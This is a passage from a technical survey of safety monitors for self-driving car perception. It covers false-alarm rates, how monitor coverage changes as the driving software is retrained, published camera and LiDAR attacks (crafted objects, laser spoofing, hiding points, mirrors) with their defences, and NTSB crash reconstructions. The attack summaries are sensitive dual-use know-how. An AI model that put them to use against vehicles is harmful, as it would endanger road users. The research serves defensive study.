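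Distances obtained using YOLO's detections disagreed with those from the stereo camera, most of all at close range. Even when an object stayed at a fixed, safe distance, the system sometimes classified it as too close in one frame and sent a brake command. A single command brought the cart to a complete stop, because the software prevented it from accelerating again until it had stopped.

The testers proposed that the cart should react only after several brake signals in a row. This would suppress isolated errors, but it would also leave the cart less distance in which to stop. At ten measurements a second, waiting for a third signal delays the reaction by at least 0.2 seconds, and the car in this report's opening example had only a third of a second to spare.

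The LiDAR monitor also failed in one case, when it either missed an obstacle in the camera's blind spot or estimated its distance poorly. It sent a brake signal only after the testers moved the obstacle. The testers later found from the LiDAR log that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, but they had not yet found the cause.

These were early tests of an experimental vehicle. The testers had shortened all the distances to fit the room, which made the results worse because the sensors were less accurate at short range than at the distances they were chosen for. Bloomfield and colleagues report no counts, so coverage and false alarms cannot be estimated from the tests. The tests do illustrate failures that a proof about an algorithm cannot rule out, such as a sensor that does not cover the place it is meant to watch, or a brake signal that comes late.

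The testers had also simulated the same cart, but found neither the blind-spot problem nor the cart's inability to accelerate after a brake signal. The simulated LiDAR ran too slowly at full detail, so they had used only its data from within 15 degrees of straight ahead. Delays in the simulator also varied between runs, so they could not repeat a test exactly. This is another reason to be cautious about Perception Simplex's simulated results, although those came from a different simulator.

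### How often plausibility checks raise false alarms

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) measured false alarms for a monitor built at Intel Labs. The monitor has two parts. One divides the area around the car into a grid, marks the cells in which LiDAR finds an obstacle, and compares them with the main channel's list of objects. The other checks that list against the laws of motion, without using a sensor. It flags any object that turns, accelerates or brakes implausibly hard, or that appears far from where its previous speed should have taken it.

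The researchers took the exact list of objects from a driving simulator and added random noise to their positions to imitate ordinary inaccuracy, which should not cause an alarm. The LiDAR part raised no false alarms until the noise reached about 0.3 metres. The motion part's false alarm rate was below 5 in 1,000.

Whether a false alarm rate of 5 in 1,000 is low depends on how many judgements the monitor makes. If the rate applies to each object at each update, a monitor that checks 30 objects ten times a second would make 18,000 judgements and raise 90 false alarms a minute. A system that braked hard at each alarm would be unusable at that rate. But many of the alarms would concern objects far from the car's path, and the researchers have a milder response in mind, in which the planning software assumes the worst about the doubtful object's position or speed.

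Buerkle and colleagues put deliberate errors into the list to measure detection. They consider a position error dangerous from about 1 metre, half the width of a lane, because it can place a car in the wrong lane or a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road. With 0.5-metre grid cells, the LiDAR part reliably detected when an object was listed at least 0.7 metres too far away. With 0.2-metre cells, it detected errors of 0.4 metres. It is less reliable when an object is listed too near, which is a safer error.

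The monitor's two checks catch different errors. If the list shows a car 2 metres too far away in every frame, its motion still looks plausible, so only the LiDAR check can reveal the error. If the position jumps in a single frame, the motion check detects it very well. The LiDAR check measures only positions, so it cannot detect errors in speed. The motion check detected sudden speed errors above 2 m/s, but constant ones reliably only above 6 m/s. The researchers regard an error of 3 m/s as dangerous because it is roughly the difference between a standing pedestrian and a moving one. A constant error of 4 m/s could therefore be dangerous and still pass both checks.

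At a simulated crossroads, the LiDAR part detected about 90% of the position errors, regardless of their size. It did about as well on real LiDAR recordings from nuScenes, another public driving data set. Most of the missed errors involved objects hidden from the sensor behind other objects. The exact list included these hidden objects, but a real perception system would often not report them, so Buerkle and colleagues expect better results in practice. Testing with injected errors can therefore make a check look worse than it is, as well as better.

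Natural errors are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) applied plausibility checks to data from roadside sensors at a German highway and a city intersection. To find faults, they looked for the statistical traces that faults leave in the data.

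### Scoring the benefit against the cost

A monitor's successes and its false alarms are easier to weigh against each other when both are shares of the same total. For the runway monitors described at the start, Dario and colleagues used three such scores:

- The safety gain is the share of all images on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
- The residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
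- The availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects its output.

Coverage is the safety gain divided by the sum of the safety gain and the residual hazard. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Monitor's input | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
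| No monitor | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft's position and attitude | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Brightness and other image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Only the monitor of position and attitude uses a simple, independent measurement, which on a real aircraft would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors. The monitor of image statistics is also simple, computing only brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and a measure of disorder, but it uses the same camera image as the network. The last monitor uses values from the network's final layers, which are neither simple nor independent measurements.

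The position monitor did hardly better than chance. It rejected 23% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, and rejecting a fifth of all images at random would have caught a fifth of the errors. It did poorly because it does not use the network's output. It tests only whether the aircraft is inside the cone of positions and angles from which the system is meant to land. A true cross-check would use the position to calculate where the runway should appear in the image, then compare the result with the network's box. Dario and colleagues did not test one, so their figures do not measure how well a cross-check works. The figures do show that a simple independent measurement is of little use unless the monitor compares it with the network's output.

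The researchers then added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness to the images. The position monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The image-statistics monitor's results varied widely. In the heaviest fog, it caught 96% of the network's errors but also rejected 94% of the correct outputs. With medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught only 16% of these errors.

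The three scores also don't show how much a needless rejection matters. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied this in simulated robot arms that perform tasks such as picking up a block. They saved the state of the simulation at many points during each attempt, then restarted it from those points to find out whether the robot would have done better by carrying on or by trying a scripted recovery. They used the records of the attempts to calculate the loss from a third response, stopping and starting again.

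If a robot can respond to an alarm only by stopping and starting again, a false alarm wastes an attempt that would have succeeded. The researchers calculated that even if a monitor detected every failing attempt immediately, the robot would finish its tasks sooner without it once false alarms exceeded 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful attempts. Their tests did not show that any real monitor was better than never intervening, although most of the monitors had scored well on conventional measures of accuracy and timing.

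The reasoning also applies to cars, but the percentages do not, because a failed attempt by these robots only wastes time, while a missed obstacle can kill someone. The check in the invented example at the start raises about 20 false alarms for each correct one, so it is worth having only if preventing one dangerous error outweighs 20 needless emergency stops. It probably does on an empty city street, but this is less clear on a busy motorway, where each needless stop may itself cause a crash.

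### When the main channel learns more

In Popov and Strigini's model, improving a main channel could make a checked system less safe. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated city. Their main channel was a single learned program that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. Their monitor had no learned parts. It tracked objects between two successive LiDAR scans, estimated how fast the car was approaching them, and braked if the distance became too short.

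The researchers saved the driving program at five stages of its training. Each version drove the same 2,400 trips without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The trips combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and four random variations. To test whether the monitor would have prevented each crash, the researchers replayed the recorded trip with the monitor switched on and allowed it to brake during the last two seconds before impact.

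The monitor prevented many crashes at every stage, but its coverage fell as the driving program improved. In normal traffic, coverage dropped from 76% with the first version to 57% with the fifth. The table compares the second version, which was safest with the monitor, and the fifth, which was safest without it.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, 2nd → 5th version | Coverage, 2nd → 5th version | Crashes per km with monitor, 2nd → 5th version |
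|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the fifth version by itself had 26% fewer crashes than the second, but with the monitor it had 18% more. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor to prevent.

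An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four traffic levels. The true figure was 0.174, so the prediction would have been 39% too low. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the main channel and the monitor together after every change to the main channel. This is much more work than the separate testing that many people recommend.

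The researchers offer their numbers only as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is on real roads. Even the best version crashed about once every three and a half kilometres on its own, far more often than any car on public roads. The driving program also made steering and braking mistakes as well as perception errors, so the coverage figures do not measure a check on perception alone. The table shows the least favourable comparison, and the fifth version with the monitor was still much safer than the first.

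The study also recorded false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of the simulation's time steps, or roughly two to six steps a minute at ten steps a second. There would be fewer separate incidents, because one incident can last for several steps. The study counted every alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false, even if it concerned the object that the car later hit. The replays left out any harm from false alarms, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was about to happen. In real traffic, braking on false alarms might have caused some rear-end collisions.

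### An easy task as a symptom

All these monitors check for danger directly. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (Deng, Gould and Zheng, 2021) provided early evidence that an easy measurement can also be used as a sign that a network has become unreliable in general.

The networks were trained to do two tasks at once. The hard task was to name the object in a picture, and the easy one was to tell how far the picture had been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). A program can rotate the pictures, so the right answer to the easy task is always available, even for new pictures without labels.

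The researchers then made hundreds of altered test sets, for example by adding blur or noise or changing the colours, and measured the accuracy on both tasks for each set. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.977 for one collection of small photographs and 0.883 for a collection of larger ones, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers fitted a line to these results and used it to estimate a network's accuracy on new test sets from its accuracy on the rotation task alone.

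| New test set | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers in street photographs (SVHN) | 24.8% | 23.1% |
| Handwritten digits from post (USPS) | 53.1% | 65.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Photographs from Caltech | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Photographs from PASCAL | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| Photographs from ImageNet | 91.0% | 87.8% |

Most of the estimates were within four percentage points of the true values, and the method showed that the network was nearly useless on house numbers. An error of three or four points can still be serious. On the small photographs, the estimate implied an error rate of 8%, but the actual rate was 12%.

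A symptom of this kind can show that a car's network is doing badly tonight, but not that it has just missed a pedestrian, because the correlation is between averages over whole test sets. For a single picture, the network can get the rotation right and the object wrong. The symptom also fails where the easy task has no clear answer. Deng and colleagues mention balls, which look much the same at any rotation, and objects of a kind that the network never learned.

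Deng and colleagues suggest that the two accuracies fall together because the tasks share most of one network, so both suffer when new conditions make the shared features unsuitable. Failure on the easy task is a useful symptom only if it accompanies failure on the main task, whereas a LiDAR check is useful for finding missed obstacles because it does not always fail when the camera network does. A cross-check can meet both requirements if the network under test performs the easy task and a separate sensor supplies the right answer. The monitor mentioned at the start, which compares the geometry of a labelled image with LiDAR points, works this way.

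Later methods use a different easy task but still rely on the network itself. *CAME* (2023) replaced rotation with a contrastive task, in which a network learns to recognise whether two altered pictures come from the same original. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) checks object detectors by altering each image in several ways and measuring how well the detector's boxes agree between the copies. In controlled tests, the score had over 90% congruence with standard measures that need labels. But like other consistency checks, it cannot reveal an object that the network misses every time.

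*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) analysed a common family of performance estimates that rely on the network's own outputs. It found that they tend to overestimate a radar detector's performance in unfamiliar conditions, and that the overestimate is closely related to how much the mix of predicted labels differs from the true mix. It proposes comparing the outputs with a reference distribution that does not depend on the detector's own labels.

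## Attack experiments on both measurements at once

Engineers can estimate the rate of accidental errors, but an attacker searches for an input on which both channels fail and puts it in front of the car.

Popov and Strigini's formula adds up Q(x) × θ(x) × (1 − C(x)) over all demands, where Q(x) is the probability of meeting demand x and θ(x) × (1 − C(x)) is the probability that the main channel fails on x and the check misses the failure. In ordinary driving, Q(x) is tiny for most strange demands. An attacker who can produce any demand at will makes Q(x) equal to 1 for the worst one, so the sum becomes the largest value of θ(x) × (1 − C(x)). Suppose both channels fail on one object shape in ten million. That shape will almost never appear on a road by chance, but an attacker who finds it can succeed every time. Low error correlation therefore gives little protection against such an attacker,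 even though it makes joint failures rare.

### An object that two networks missed

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, were the first to attack camera and LiDAR detection together with a single physical object. They targeted Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that use one neural network to find objects in camera images and another to find them in LiDAR data. Designers of such systems usually assume that at least one network will be right. The researchers used a computer search to slightly alter the shape of an everyday object, because shape affects both the image and the laser reflections. They counted an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object, in which case no rule for combining the two outputs could have recovered it.

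They first inserted the objects digitally into 100 recorded road scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h. Both networks missed an altered traffic cone and an altered bench in every scene, and an altered toy car in 91 to 97 scenes, depending on the networks. The alterations moved points on the surface by little more than 3 cm on average. Random alterations of about the same average size hid the cone in only 8% of cases. Tests on objects with ordinary wear and tear would therefore have greatly underestimated how often a deliberate search for alterations could hide an object.

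| Test | Unaltered object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Cone inserted into recorded scenes, camera and LiDAR | detected in 100 of 100 scenes | detected in 0 of 100 |
| Full-size cube on a real road, LiDAR only | detected in 84 of 99 frames | detected in 1 of 108 |
| Miniature cone in a laboratory, camera and LiDAR | detected at 19 of 20 positions | detected at 2 of 20 |
| Cone in simulated driving at 30 km/h | 0 crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

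The researchers knew every detail of the networks they attacked. Keeping these details secret would have helped only somewhat, since a toy car altered to defeat one pair of networks also went undetected by other pairs about 75% of the time. Defences were also only partly effective. Smoothing the sensor data cut the attack's success rate to 66% for the cone, and retraining the camera network on altered objects cut it to 69% for the bench. Neither defence harmed detection of normal objects.

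Both channels in this attack were learned, which limits what it shows about a simple cross-check. The altered cone was still a solid object a metre high that reflected laser pulses. Depth clustering, the geometric routine in Perception Simplex, has no training for an attacker to exploit, and its theorem suggests that it would separate such an object from the road at 7 metres, but Cao and colleagues did not test a routine of that kind. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of LiDAR security, likewise describes crafted objects as exploiting weaknesses in learned software and depending on particular network designs. The cone is therefore strong evidence against relying on two learned detectors, but much weaker evidence against a check with no learned parts.

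### False and missing LiDAR returns

A check with no learned parts still depends on the sensor's readings. LiDAR calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a basic sensor cannot distinguish its own echo from other laser light that arrives in the same time window. An attacker with a laser can therefore create points where there is nothing, or make the points on a real object disappear.

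False LiDAR points can make a car brake for an object that isn't there. Researchers could create about ten of them in 2017 and about 200 in 2020. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) created more than 6,000, three times as many as a real car just ahead would produce. But they could draw a chosen shape, such as a car or a person, on only one of the LiDAR models they tested, which dated from 2016. Newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random or mark the pulses with a pattern. Manufacturers added these features to keep neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other. The features prevented chosen shapes but not random false points, whose number ranged from 28 on one newer model to more than 19,000 on another.

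Missing points are worse for an obstacle check, because the check then raises no alarm. In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) succeeded 92.7% of the time in removing 90% of an obstacle's points from the scan made by a vehicle moving at 5 km/h. Adding a camera did not make up for the loss, and the detection rates of three systems that fuse camera and LiDAR data fell by 43% to 76%.

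Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested such attacks at road speeds in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in February 2025. They hid a pedestrian standing beside a private test road from a car approaching at up to 60 km/h, starting the attack from about 110 metres away. The table gives the share of cases in which the detection software missed the pedestrian. The attack figures were measured at 60 km/h. Both sensors are of the newer kind, but only the second marks its pulses.

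| Distance to pedestrian | Sensor without marked pulses: no attack → attack | Sensor with marked pulses: no attack → attack |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% → 100% | 30% → 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% → 100% | 47% → 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% → 96% | 51% → 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting the reaction time. On the first sensor, the attack worked almost down to that distance. On the second, the software missed the pedestrian half the time at 20 to 30 metres, with or without the attack. The two sensors also used different detection software, so the table does not isolate the effect of marking the pulses. Marking is not reliable protection either. In a stationary test on another sensor that marks its pulses, the attack hid a real car 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

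The same researchers also attacked a vehicle driven by Autoware, which found obstacles by Euclidean clustering, a classical method that groups neighbouring LiDAR points without a neural network. Normally the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the car at up to 5 km/h. A geometric routine cannot group points it never receives, and the proof for depth clustering also assumes that the beams return. When the researchers instead created a ghost wall, the vehicle braked from 15 km/h to a stop and stayed there until the attack ended.

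Whether a LiDAR attack leads to a crash depends on what else the car uses. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists LiDAR dominating the fusion as one of the conditions for a hidden object to lead to a collision. If the main channel uses only cameras, blinding the LiDAR disables the check but does not by itself cause a crash, whereas one attack can defeat both channels if they share the LiDAR. Cameras may also fail to expose false LiDAR points. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) showed that an attacker who knew nothing about the algorithms of five fusion models could defeat them with a few tens of false points, placed in line with a real object as seen by the camera. A likely reason is that the camera confirms an object in that direction but does not directly measure its distance.

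Some newer attacks don't use a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a LiDAR on a vehicle moving below 10 km/h, and succeeded in 167 of 200 cases from within 4 metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used plain mirrors to make objects appear and disappear, and tested in simulation how this affected driving. Marked pulses would not reveal a mirror, because the light that comes back is the sensor's own.

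Sensor designers have responded with stronger marking of their pulses. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, from October 2026, describes a LiDAR chip that changes random parameters with every pulse and is meant to measure distance only from its own echoes. The paper notes that adapted attacks still work on sensors that rely on timing patterns alone.

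### Testing a detection against physics

A real car blocks the view behind it, which gives a simple way to test for fake cars. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that three leading types of LiDAR detector would accept a fake car 5 to 8 metres ahead made of only 60 points, when a real car at that distance produces about 2,000. The detectors had learned that a car may show few points when it is mostly hidden, but not that something must be in front of it to hide it. Attacks that exploited this gap succeeded about 80% of the time.

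The researchers' defence, CARLO, applies up to two tests to each detected car. The quick one takes all the LiDAR points in the car's direction and computes

g = points behind the car / all points in that direction.

As an invented example, suppose that 1,960 of 2,000 points lie on a real car and the other 40 lie behind it, where pulses passed through its windows. Then g is 0.02. If a fake car consists of 60 points and another 900 lie on the road and buildings behind it, g is 0.94. Points on the ground make the difference less clear, so CARLO sends doubtful cases to a slower test, which calculates how much of the supposed car's volume the laser pulses have crossed. Pulses can cross most of a fake car's volume because it is empty space, but little of a real car's. The whole procedure takes 8.5 milliseconds per car on average.

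CARLO reduced the average success rate of the attacks to 5.5%. A redesigned network that makes better use of the same physics reduced it to 2.3%. At least 99.5% of the detections that CARLO rejected were fakes, and the real cars it rejected were all 40 metres away or more. However, every test scene contained a planted fake car, so mistakes would make up a larger share of the rejections in ordinary traffic, where fakes are rare. CARLO still fills a gap in the cross-checks described earlier, because the braking rule in Perception Simplex cannot catch ghost objects.

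Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. The success rate of an attack with full access to one of the networks fell from over 95% to below 5%, and a version redesigned to evade CARLO also failed. But Sun and colleagues had assumed that an attacker could create at most 200 points. Sato and colleagues later created 6,000, with which an attacker could draw a complete car and overwrite the background behind it. This would leave little for CARLO to detect. They conclude that defences based on the old limit may fail, but their measurements support this only for the one older sensor on which they could draw chosen shapes.

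Removing points was a simpler way to defeat CARLO, which examines only detected cars and so can't check one that has vanished from the scan. The removal attack by Cao and colleagues also got past a defence designed for hidden objects. They proposed two detectors of their own. One caught 91.2% of attacks but wrongly flagged 17.5% of normal data, while the other caught all of them and wrongly flagged 0.02%. If the 0.02% rate applies to each scan, a LiDAR making ten scans a second would still produce a false alarm about every eight minutes.

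### When a safe and an unsafe course look identical

How well each defence worked depended on which readings the attacker could falsify. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, October 2026) proves a general result about this. The paper is about mobile radio networks, not perception. A learned controller manages the load on the network's cells, and a monitor can hand control to a verified fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker can own.

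Suppose a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings. A rule that uses only those readings must give the same answer in both cases, so it either interrupts the safe course or lets the unsafe one continue. A better algorithm, more computing power or less noise cannot change this.

Al-Eryani then works out when an attacker can create such a pair. If the attacker controls up to q channels and the monitor does not know which, the attacker can do this unless the remaining readings still determine whether the system is safe after any 2q channels are removed. The number is 2q because the attacker only has to falsify half of the channels on which the two courses differ, since the monitor then cannot tell which half was falsified.

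Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors and an attacker can falsify one of them. If one sensor reports an obstacle and the other reports a clear road, either the obstacle is real and the second reading is false, or the road is clear and the first reading is false. The readings are the same in both cases, so the car cannot tell which is true. The condition fails here because removing two sensors leaves none. A third sensor that measures the same thing makes the cases distinguishable, because the two unaffected sensors form a majority. The car needs five sensors if the attacker can falsify two.

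A channel that the attacker cannot reach helps more than another exposed one. If the trusted channels alone can determine whether the system is safe, the attacker can falsify all the others without deceiving the monitor. In Al-Eryani's model of a six-cell network, a third trusted counter raised the number of corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate from two to six, which was all of the untrusted ones. The monitor also only needs to know whether the system is safe, not its full state. For some definitions of overload, this let the monitor in that model tolerate two or three corrupted channels instead of one.

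A monitor that does not meet the condition can still preserve safety by switching to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the readings is unsafe. In a simulated attack, a monitor following this rule switched in time, while one that accepted the attacker's preferred interpretation let the load deviation grow to 53 times the safe limit. However, the rule also lets the attacker trigger the fallback at will. A cross-check that brakes whenever its channels disagree has the same weakness, and the ghost wall in the Autoware experiment shows the harm this can do. If the attacker can falsify both channels, there may be an obstacle even when both report a clear road, so a monitor following this rule would never let the car move.

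These applications to cars are analogies. The theorem assumes a linear model and a fixed set of corrupted channels, and its safety guarantee also assumes noiseless measurements. Camera images and neural networks don't fit these assumptions. The impossibility argument carries over more easily, because any fixed rule gives the same output for the same input.

Jammed LiDAR scans are a close parallel. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) reports that real returns cannot be identified from the points alone, so it uses the full waveform, a more detailed record of the returning light. But a car that can slow down may not need to recover the scene. Sato and colleagues expect jamming to be easy to detect from the random pattern it leaves in the scan, even if real points are not easy to tell from false ones, and recommend a fail-safe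 response such as slowing down.

Al-Eryani also points out that authenticating a channel does not make its content true. In certified control, the LiDAR would sign a reading even if an attacker's laser had caused it. If that reading lay beyond the stopping distance, the monitor would count it as evidence of a clear road.

### From attack success to coverage

An attack's 96% success rate applies only where somebody mounts that attack, and these experiments do not measure how often that would happen. The rate therefore does not mean that a check misses 96% of dangerous errors. A check that catches half of all accidental errors but none of those caused by a certain attack has a coverage of 0.5 on a road without attackers and zero where that attack is mounted. Combining the two into one figure would require knowing how often attacks happen, which could change as soon as an attacker learned how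 the check works.

None of these experiments attacked a camera network paired with a separate, unlearned LiDAR check. The altered cone defeated two networks, and the laser defeated a LiDAR routine on a vehicle that relied on it to find obstacles. To defeat the pair, an attacker would have to fool the camera network and hide the same object from the LiDAR. Cao and colleagues chose a single object partly because separate attacks on the two sensors would cost more and need precise coordination. But if the camera network already misses an object without being attacked, attacking the LiDAR is enough.

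The experiments also provide little evidence of how practical the attacks would be in real traffic. Sato and colleagues call their equipment costly, and they assumed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. A person drove the car in the 60 km/h tests, and the self-driving vehicle crashed at walking pace, at night, on a private road. More than a year later, *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* still described laser attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles. Commercial robotaxis may also have countermeasures that outsiders cannot test, and Sato and colleagues notified companies that use LiDAR before publishing.

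## Accidents and deployed vehicles

Crashes on public roads involve errors that nobody introduced on purpose, so they show what a check would have to catch in practice. Investigators have reconstructed a few of these crashes almost second by second from data the cars recorded.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the vehicle, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system, including a LiDAR on the roof, eight radars and cameras. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

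| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the Volvo's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the Volvo's path |
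| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the Volvo's path |

Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because pedestrians away from a crossing had no goal either. The software had to classify someone continuously as a pedestrian to be able to predict that they would cross.

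The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which included any need to brake harder than 7 m/s². In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up only about a second before impact.

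The recorded speeds imply that the Volvo was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, travelling at 19.3 m/s. To stop in that distance, it needed a steady deceleration of

19.3² / (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s².

Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber's software limited it to 7 m/s². When the delay ended, the software still could not prevent the collision within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the severity of a collision. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about 28 km/h.

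### The braking system that was switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, Uber's radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

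Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. It estimated that, on average, the system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, the system avoided the collision by slowing the car enough for the woman to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h.

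The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. Volvo was also testing its own product, and the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, while the car had been travelling at 44 to 45 mph. A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, gives the simulation some support. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

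This is evidence for a separate second channel, but not for a check that only measures whether something is there, because Volvo's system combined a camera with radar and had to classify the pedestrian before it braked.

### What an existence check would have shown

A check only on whether an obstacle exists would probably have raised no alarm in Tempe. Perception Simplex compares the obstacles that LiDAR finds with the main channel's list, and Uber's system had an object on its list at the right place. The system detected the object but predicted its path incorrectly. This description fits the recorded data better than the summary by Bansal and colleagues, in which changing classifications led the system to ignore the pedestrian's existence.

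The corridor check by Pan and colleagues might have done more, since it brakes for any object in the car's path, whether or not the main channel has detected it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the Volvo's path, the car was about 28 metres away. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.15 seconds for one LiDAR rotation and processing, it would have slowed to about 8 km/h by the point of impact. But the corridor check takes its path from the main system, whose planned path at that moment went around her. If the corridor therefore appeared clear until 1.2 seconds before impact, the impact speed would have been about 32 km/h. These rough estimates ignore the extra time braking would have given her to get out of the way.

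A check that also measured movement could have reacted earlier. The woman took about 2.4 seconds to cross the lane next to the Volvo's, and a routine that compared successive LiDAR scans could have measured her speed and direction without classifying her. Uber made a similar change after the crash by keeping an object's past positions even if its class changed. However, such a check may brake unnecessarily for every pedestrian who walks briskly up to the kerb and then stops.

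Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept Volvo's system active alongside its own. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's statement that false alarms had not increased as a result. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this shows little about how often the car would have braked needlessly at the speed of the crash.

### Three obstacles that the cars missed

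The other three fatal crashes that Bansal and colleagues surveyed fit their description of missed obstacles much better. All three involved Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. The cars had cameras, radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors, but no LiDAR.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph (119 km/h) drove into the side of a semi-trailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

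NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) describes a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. A Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) passed under a trailer whose lower edge was 1.1 metres above the road, and the driver died. Tesla told investigators that the camera system had not consistently tracked the truck, and that its detections had never matched the radar's.

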